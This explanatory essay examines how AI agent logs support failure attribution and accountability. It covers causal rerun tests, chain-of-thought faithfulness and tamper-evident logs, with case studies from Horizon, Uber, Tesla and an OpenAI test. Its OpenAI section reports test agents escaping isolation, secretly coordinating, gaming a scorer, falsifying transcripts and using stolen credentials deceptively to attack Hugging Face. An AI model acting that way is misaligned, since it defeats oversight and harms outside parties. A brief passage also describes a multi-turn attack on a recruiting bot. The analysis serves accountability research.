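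High scores on newer tests may also be misleading. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs that researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run. This makes the right answer certain, but an inserted error may look different from a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that Who&When Pro contains cues that give away the answer. On another test, a simple program that read one turn at a time did worse than GPT-4.1 on natural errors and matched it overall only because it did better on inserted ones.

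People seem to agree on the answer more often than the experts' doubts suggest. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked each of 486 failed runs, and at least two of them agreed on 98.2% of the runs from one source and 91.9% from another, where the runs averaged 120 steps. These rates are for runs in which an agent made a mistake. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. The hospital's log might have been removed for the same reason if the calendar service's error had been the whole problem.

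In this research, the "responsible agent" is always a piece of software. An engineer can use its identity to decide what to repair, but somebody else has to work out which people are responsible for that software and whether they did anything wrong.

### Running the decision again

Investigators can look for a cause more directly by changing one step, running the program again and seeing whether the outcome changes. Mahale (2026) shows in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that this can mislead even an investigator who knows exactly how the program works.

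In Mahale's artificial program, a search returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an action copies the search result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. The program also tosses a coin before the search and another after it, but neither toss affects anything. In the run he examines, the search and the action were both 1, so the outcome was 1.

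To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws that step's value at random, reruns the later steps and compares the average outcome with the original. The later steps can make new random draws or reuse the original ones.

| Step | Effect with new draws | Effect with the original draws |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss before the search | −0.50 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Coin toss after the search | −0.05 | 0 |
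| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new draws, the irrelevant first toss appears to matter as much as the search, because rerunning the program from that point also redraws the search. Reusing the original draws removes this error but creates another. In the one run in ten where the action reverses the search result, one of the two is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the search returns, and the search's measured effect is exactly zero. But if the action is held at its original value, redrawing the search changes the average outcome by 0.25. A measured effect of zero therefore doesn't show that a component had no influence on the outcome.

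Investigators can also disagree about what counts as the cause. Mahale compared his measure with a rule by Jaineet Shah, which selects the last step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. Over 60 runs, Shah's rule always selected the action, while Mahale's measure selected the search in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and his own finds the step that made the difference. In a dispute over the candidate's fare, each party could choose the method that attributed the outcome to someone else.

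Redrawing a step also fails when the step always produces the same result. If the framework turns every calendar error into an empty result, redrawing that step changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero. The investigator must substitute a different result instead. For example, the team could rerun the conversation 100 times with the empty result and 100 times with a plain error message. If the model invented a time in 30 of the first set and 1 of the second, that would be good evidence against the framework's default. This test wouldn't require an exact copy of the original run.

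A model's output is hard to reproduce exactly. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness turned off. It still gave 80 different answers, because the load on the servers affected the calculation. Software built to avoid this gave the same answer every time.

Mahale lists twelve requirements for a record that would support this kind of investigation. They include the order, inputs and outputs of every step, the source of each random draw, the software and hardware that ran the model, and the state of outside systems, such as the hospital's calendar at 14:02. The record must also identify tools that are unsafe to run again, so that investigators don't send the candidate another hundred invitations. A team can easily record the source of the random draws if it plans to from the start, but nobody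 can add it afterwards. A team that rents its model from OpenAI probably couldn't obtain all of this information.

Mahale tested his measures only on artificial programs. He also published a plan for testing whether ordinary traces identify the steps that caused a decision, but he had no live system to run it on.

### From a cause to a responsible party

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to identify the parties responsible for a harm from the components that caused it. They define *provenance* as a record of how each component and party contributed. They measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm as things happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised. Under their proposal, a party is responsible only if it could reasonably have foreseen the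 harm, and its share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution.

Suppose 30% of conversations with a failed calendar search end in a wasted journey. This would have fallen to 0% with the agent team's check, to 5% with a framework that reported the error, and to 20% with a more cautious model. The causal contributions are then 30 percentage points for the team, 25 for the framework's maintainer and 10 for OpenAI. If only the team and OpenAI could have foreseen false invitations, the team is three times as responsible as OpenAI, and the maintainer isn't responsible. If a user had already warned the maintainer about the framework's default, the shares would be 46% for the team, 38% for the maintainer and 15% for OpenAI.

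One email to the maintainer therefore makes a large difference, and the agent's log doesn't contain it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame similarly depends on what each party believed. Hu and colleagues judge foresight by what a reasonably informed party in the same role would have expected, so a firm cannot reduce its share of responsibility by keeping poor documentation.

The shares also depend on the alternative the investigator imagines. "A more cautious model" could mean one that invents times slightly less often or one that never does. Hu and colleagues assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification. Their conditions fix only the ratio between the other parties' shares and leave the institutions' share undetermined. The 38% and 46% above assume that institutions bear no responsibility.

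The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline liable for its chatbot's statements on the evidence of a screenshot, so Hu and colleagues' claim that explicit provenance is the necessary condition for responsible agents is too strong. Provenance is more useful for dividing responsibility among the firms behind a chatbot.

### What the model read

The essay's developer argues that a log must show everything the model received, and supports this with an informal test of Maya, the program that screens nurses. An attacker made small off-topic requests for six turns before making the main one. The program sent the model the earlier conversation either as a single block of text inside the latest message or as a list of separate messages. Maya stayed in its role as a recruiter 54% of the time with the single block and 0% with the separate messages.

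The Working Prototype suggests this happened because the model read the single block as a continuous story about a professional recruiter, but the test did not check that explanation. The advantage also shrank in a session where Maya had already slipped twice, and by the tenth turn, after three failures, both formats had failed completely. The essay doesn't give the number of conversations, so 54% could mean 7 out of 13 or 540 out of 1,000. Even 7 out of 13 against none out of 13 would be hard to explain by chance, but the result comes from one prompt and one kind of attack, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

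Even so, the test shows that a log can contain every word of a conversation and still omit the cause of a failure. If a log stored only the words, the two versions would look the same until Maya's reply. The hospital's log has this weakness because its second entry records that the framework sent nine messages but not how it arranged them. A log of the exact text would show the arrangement, which either the agent team chose or the framework set by default.

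### What the model wrote about its reasons

A team can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and store that text in the log. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. The stored reasoning for the false invitation might read, "The calendar is empty on Thursday, so ten o'clock is free." The model generated this explanation too, and it could be wrong about why the model offered a time.

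*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the evidence. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, models often based their answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other researchers found in 2026 that models may keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But there is also evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Choosing an interview time is easy, so a model could probably do it without writing any reasoning.

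Faithfulness also seems to depend on where and how cues about preferences reach the model, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report it systematically in its safety reports. An agent team therefore can't look up how far to trust the reasoning of the model it uses.

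The team can test the reasoning in a particular case. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor the model gave as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the model wrote that ten o'clock was free because the calendar was empty, the team could add a booking at ten and run the conversation again. If the model still offered ten o'clock, its stated reason was probably not the real one. Written reasoning is useful for deciding what to test but weak evidence on its own.

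### Who can alter or withhold a log

The agent team stores the log, which may be used as evidence against the team, so the hospital needs a way to check that nobody has changed it. A *tamper-evident* log reveals changes but can't prevent them. *aiAuthZ* describes a typical design, a chain of hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces such chains to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents.

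*aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a version in which each entry has a number, the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash, calculated from the number, the previous hash and the entry's contents. If someone changes the fourth entry from "calendar error" to "Thursday free", the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in the fifth entry.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent false record. The hospital could detect this only if it had a copy of an earlier hash, which the team could send it every evening. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that if the operator keeps the only copy of a log, others still have to trust the operator. An agent with access to its own records could also alter them, so *Agentic process evidence* (2026) keeps the log and its signing key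 where the agent's tools cannot reach them.

Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says that its tamper-evident recorder does not guarantee a complete record. *Hearsay* (2026), an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, found that thirteen keep nothing an outsider can check, and the other three keep only a log that the framework writes. In an ordinary run of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, a separate recorder captured four messages, while SWE-agent's own record contained only the last two.

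An investigator can find gaps by comparing the log with a record that another party keeps. Zhao sets out how to do this for companies' claims about their agents. The company must first specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record and how to reach a verdict. The possible verdicts are that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

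Suppose the agent team claims that every invitation in March offered a time that was free in the calendar. Its own log contains 1,200 invitations, all correct, but the messaging service delivered 1,203. The team can't support its claim without evidence about the three invitations missing from its log, and if even one of them offered a time that wasn't free, the claim is false.

The agent team can also withhold its log unless a contract or a court requires the team to disclose it. Protecting privacy can remove evidence too. *aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain. Erasing them protects the candidate's personal data and leaves proof that the program made a decision, but nobody can later check what time the program offered.

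Speed is a poor reason not to keep a tamper-evident log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports tests in which checking each action before it ran and recording it in such a log typically added 8.3 milliseconds.

It's harder to combine records from several companies. Mahale points out that each company may hold only part of the trace, and recommends that they all use a common identifier for each run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, if the candidate's own AI assistant accepts the false slot and cancels her shift at another hospital, the agent team's log will contain the acceptance but not the cancellation.

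### Which parties a good log can identify

A log that starts with the candidate's message does not provide traceability in Kroll's sense, because it leaves out the program's design and development. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a longer record that covers the model's training, a company's decision to use it, the tests, the release and later monitoring. The record includes approvals and waivers as well as technical entries. In the hospital case, it might show that a named manager approved the release on March 3 without a test of calendar failures.

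| Party | What a good log could show | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent team | Its instructions, settings, tests and approvals | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Hospital | Calendar failures, complaints and who opened the log | What its staff understood |
| Framework maintainer | The framework's version and how it handled the error | Why the maintainer chose that default, and whether anyone had warned it |
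| Model supplier | The model's name, and the text it received and produced | Training data, safety tests and reasons for releasing the model |

The supplier is the hardest party to assess. Suppose OpenAI had trained the model on thousands of conversations in which an assistant always confirms an appointment. That might explain why the model offered a time instead of apologising, but the hospital's log would not record it. Rerunning the conversation could show how often the model invents a time, but not which training choice caused this.

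Even the model's name may not identify it reliably. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the documented one.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that suppliers record where their training data came from, how they trained each version and who approved its release. Customers could then refer to those records in their own logs. The developers of OLMo, an open model, already publish much of this information. A supplier with secret training methods could keep the same records and show them only to auditors.

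Until suppliers do this, a log will contain more about the party that keeps it than about any other. An investigator who has the agent team's instructions, settings and approvals, but only a model name from OpenAI, will find dozens of choices by the team and none by the supplier. The investigator may then assign most of the responsibility to the team, as the essay's developer expects, partly because the team kept better records.

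## Case reports of failures and their records

Four well-known failures provide real cases for checking whether the party that keeps the records gets more of the blame. In one, faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of people who ran British post offices. Two are fatal crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla. In the most recent, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

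Four questions apply to every case: who held the record, who could read it, whose conduct it showed, and who bore the consequences. Only OpenAI's case involves language models, but courts and official investigators have spent years on the other three, so the last question is easier to answer in those cases.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Around 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system for sales and accounts, in its branches across Britain. Sub-postmasters ran many of the branches under contract. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, designed and operated the system. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed it should, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster responsible for the shortfall. More than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015, according to *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*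 (Rowe, 2026).

Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) sets out the High Court's findings about the software and explains in detail who could see which records.

Horizon's most reliable record was its audit data, which included every keystroke in a branch. Fujitsu kept this data in write-once storage. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for extracts and, beyond a certain number each year, paid hundreds of pounds per request. In disputes with sub-postmasters, it usually relied on its own management data instead.

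The management data and the audit data could disagree. In October 2012, a customer paid a £76.09 telephone bill at the post office in Lepton, and the management data showed the sub-postmaster reversing the payment. The Post Office demanded the money from him and he paid, but he denied reversing anything and hired a forensic accountant. The audit data then showed that he had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over such a sum, and Fraser observed that if the sub-postmaster had not done so, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

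The management data had other weaknesses. Its clock differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young found that some users could change reports without a documented request, test or approval. The Post Office relied on these reports as evidence. Fraser thought it "obvious common sense" to consult the audit data in a serious dispute, especially before prosecuting anyone. He did not accept Fujitsu's fees as an excuse for not consulting it.

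Sub-postmasters could see much less. Horizon let them view their own transactions for 42 days, later extended to 60, and print them on a till roll. One Post Office witness used the length of the courtroom to show how long the roll for one busy day would be. Even a sub-postmaster who read every line could not have found a fault in the central systems. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held that evidence.

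Some of the entries were not the sub-postmasters' work. Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and a Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu kept no log of what its most powerful users did before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it logged only when they signed in and out. The equivalent in the hospital case would be if the agent team could add "approved by recruiter" to the log with no record of who had added it.

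A false log entry is worse than a missing one because it gives an investigator the wrong name instead of leaving them uncertain. The essay's developer has in mind builders who read their own log and accept what they find. Fujitsu and the Post Office did the opposite, using their records of what other people had supposedly done to hold those people liable.

Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that there was a real risk of it causing shortfalls. He also had doubts about the version that replaced it in 2010, although both sides' experts considered the version in use from 2017 fairly robust. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

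Much of the evidence against the two companies came from internal documents. In 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that one bug "has been around for years". In July 2016, the Post Office's chief executive asked for a report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. Later that day, a colleague who had set up a review told staff to stand down. That month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its computer systems as not fit for purpose. On July 28, the Post Office's solicitors wrote to the sub-postmasters that investigations consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches. It took emails and board papers to show what the organisation knew, although a record of keystrokes could have cleared an individual sub-postmaster.

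### Who has answered for Horizon

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams has been examining who at the Post Office knew what, and when, which Fraser did not decide. Its first report, in July 2025, called the effect on the victims catastrophic, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case* (2026). The report also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. Williams expects to publish his final report in early 2027.

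No one has yet stood trial over the prosecutions. Police are focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution by late November 2026, but Rowe reports that the files may not be ready for prosecutors until late 2027 or early 2028. The solicitors' regulator has brought a disciplinary case against the Post Office's former general counsel, who held that role during the High Court case. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026), the disciplinary case concerns her alleged failure to co-operate with the inquiry by giving oral evidence, not the prosecutions.

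Taxpayers have paid most of the compensation. Victims had received more than £1.7 billion by September 30, 2026. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of recipients at 14,000, an average of about £120,000 each. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* (2026) reports that, as of July, Fujitsu had not paid any compensation directly to sub-postmasters and was discussing a contribution with the government while bidding to extend its existing public contracts.

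In Bovens's terms, the Post Office and the government are now answering to several forums at once, though this comes more than two decades after the first convictions. The company that built the software and held the best record of it has so far paid the victims nothing directly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake.

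The car recorded both its driving software and its operator. Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for an extended period towards the place where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it.

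Other evidence showed that Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

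The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. The board also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to keep them alert, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were that Herzberg, the pedestrian, had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona had not supervised the tests properly.

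Uber could have used the cabin recordings to check whether its operators were watching the road, but it rarely did. A few hours of viewing might have revealed any inattention before anyone died. After the crash, the cabin recording became the main evidence against the operator, an Uber employee.

The NTSB cannot punish anyone. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not give detailed reasons. A grand jury later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

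The operator was probably easier to prosecute than Uber. The video showed one person neglecting one duty in the seconds before a death. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to connect that death to a braking setting, a staffing cut and a missing safety plan, which were the work of different people over many months. This is the problem of many hands, and it remained even though investigators had found out what most of those people had done.

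### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish defines a *moral crumple zone* as a situation in which people wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

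Elish developed the idea from several famous accidents and the press coverage of them. In two of these, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of an Air France airliner, early accounts focused on the operators and the pilots. *This morning's Observer column*, which is about her work, puts Uber's safety driver in the same position.

The term fits Tempe only in part. The operator's control was limited, since she could not change how the software classified pedestrians or fill the second seat that Uber had left empty. But she could have watched the road, and had agreed to do so. She may have deserved some blame, though less than she received. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, so part of the fault lies with whoever designed a job that required her to do it alone for hours.

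Sub-postmasters are a clearer example because many had done nothing wrong and had no control over the software, yet for years their convictions helped protect Horizon's reputation.

Detailed records can make a crumple zone more likely if they cover the operator more closely than anyone else. Uber's camera recorded the person in the driver's seat but not the managers' decision to halve the crew. A log of every recruiter's click at the hospital would have the same bias. It would include the name of a recruiter who had only seconds to approve each invitation, but not the names of the managers who gave her 10,000 to approve.

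### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while reaching for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was on. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee's mistake was never much in doubt, but it was harder to establish what the car had done because Tesla had most of the evidence. Minutes after the crash, the car had sent a record of it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla said it did not have this record. Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and their lawyers eventually had a hacker recover the data from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla then found the copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence, while Tesla said it had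 made an honest mistake.

The plaintiffs' expert used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had been steering and that the car had not given an urgent warning to take over before the intersection. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the cruise control. Both arguments depend on the same few seconds of data, and once the two sides could read it, their dispute shifted from whether the data existed to what it meant.

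The plaintiffs were able to proceed because deleting a file does not always erase it and the wrecked car's computer had survived. If the agent team deleted its log, the hospital would have no equivalent of that computer to examine, because the program runs on the team's own servers. The hospital would have to rely on a copy held by someone else, such as the messaging service's record of deliveries. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence, but an order achieves little while the firm believes, or claims, that it has none.

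In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The compensatory awards are Tesla's third of about $129 million. The remaining $86 million or so corresponds to McGee's share of the fault, and he had already settled separately with the plaintiffs.

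More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, and the rest is compensation for its share of the harm. A record of the crash is mostly relevant to that share. Punitive damages depend more on what a company knew and what it told its customers, which the car's data could not show. The jury gave no reasons, so how much the recovered data influenced either figure is unknown.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't pay $200 million in punitive damages when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia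 want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If applied to Tesla's own share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

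OpenAI had built the models, was running the test and kept the transcripts, but it did not realise at first what had happened. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was how OpenAI found out that its own models were behind the attack. The transcripts did not help prevent the breach because nobody was reading them at the time.

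On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis is titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Its three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment, but they accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

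The study covered about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had an impossible task. The test's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the required way. The creators therefore also contributed to the outcome, although they had not intended to set impossible tasks.

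Wijk and colleagues checked whether the transcripts were complete by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could do this because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, and covered a little over 90% of what those agents had done on the message board.

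Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had followed the rules. This gave them a reason to tamper with the record, as a firm might have if it expected its log to count against it. The investigators found no sign of larger falsifications but could not rule them out.

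Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and nobody could have read them all in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. In one case, an assistant's summary did not make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials and a misleading description to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

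OpenAI controlled what the investigators could see and publish. It chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems and its response to the incident. It selected the transcripts, although it provided more when asked. It could remove non-public information from the published analysis, and it limited quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty excerpts. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit they considered whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

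A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under these restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets. The comparison is fair, because the NTSB can compel a company to produce evidence, whereas METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission. But the alternative was probably no outside analysis, and OpenAI showed these investigators far more than Fujitsu showed any sub-postmaster.

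METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave, and the work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). The agents' transcripts cannot show this because they begin after the training.

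### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the attack and that it had made mistakes. It admitted in its report that it had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The behaviour had emerged in its research systems in May, more than two months before the breach, and OpenAI concluded that its training had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI promises tighter access to its research network, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central team for handling incidents.

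OpenAI had detailed records and took responsibility for what its agents did, which fits the essay's argument, but the records may not be why it did so. OpenAI was the builder, the operator and the model supplier, so there was hardly anyone else to share the responsibility with. It also had little to gain by denying its part once Hugging Face knew about the attack. And the most damaging admissions concern what its staff overlooked before July, which the transcripts of the attack could not have shown.

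Responsibility is harder to settle when an outside organisation runs the test. AI companies have attributed some other breaches in 2026 to incorrectly set up tests. OpenAI said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation firm Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

Calling a test misconfigured shifts attention from the model's builder to whoever prepared the test. To check the claim, an investigator would need the evaluator's settings, the agent's transcript and any instructions that passed between the two firms, and these records may be held by different companies. Even if the claim is true, a wrong setting may explain how an agent could reach a real company's computers, but not why the agent attacked them or why nobody stopped it.

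### Whom the records counted against

In the three older cases, the record counted first against the person using the software. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters for entries under their names, and the cabin video led to the operator's conviction. McGee was at fault before anyone had recovered the Tesla's data, and the jury still gave him two-thirds of the responsibility afterwards. The essay predicted that a clear record would concentrate responsibility on the builder. This came true most fully at OpenAI, where the same company built and used the software.

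Builders faced more blame when outsiders could read two further kinds of record. The first kind showed what the software had done, like the data from the Tesla. The second showed what the company had known or decided, like the Post Office's emails. The six lines of the hospital's log are the first kind. They would probably bring the agent team some blame, but less than a memo in which an engineer had warned about calendar failures.

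Access to records does not fully explain these outcomes. The NTSB read Uber's records and publicly criticized the company, but the operator was still the only person convicted. Prosecutors need evidence that fits a particular crime, juries can punish a company only if somebody sues it, and a large firm can afford a settlement that an individual cannot. Four cases are far too few to separate these influences from the effect of the records.

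The four cases are also not a representative sample. They became famous because people died or went to prison, or because the company was already famous. When a log settles a dispute over a missed interview in an afternoon, nobody writes about it. Cases also go unreported when the builder deleted the record, no hacker found a copy and the user quietly paid. The four cases may therefore exaggerate how often the truth comes out, and they can't be used to estimate how often records lead to the right party.

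| Case | Who held the record | Who could read it | Whose conduct it showed | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fujitsu held the audit data; the Post Office held management data | Fujitsu; the Post Office on request; sub-postmasters saw a few weeks of their own transactions | Sub-postmasters, sometimes falsely; internal documents later showed what the companies knew | Sub-postmasters first; later mainly taxpayers, through compensation |
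| Tempe | Uber | Uber, the police and the NTSB | The operator on video; the software and Uber's decisions in other records | The operator was convicted; Uber settled privately |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla, with a recoverable copy in the car | Tesla at first; the plaintiffs after a hacker recovered the data | The driver and Autopilot | Tesla, subject to its appeal; the driver settled |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI; three outside investigators on OpenAI's terms | The agents; OpenAI's own report described its staff's failures | Hugging Face suffered the breach; OpenAI accepted responsibility and promised changes |
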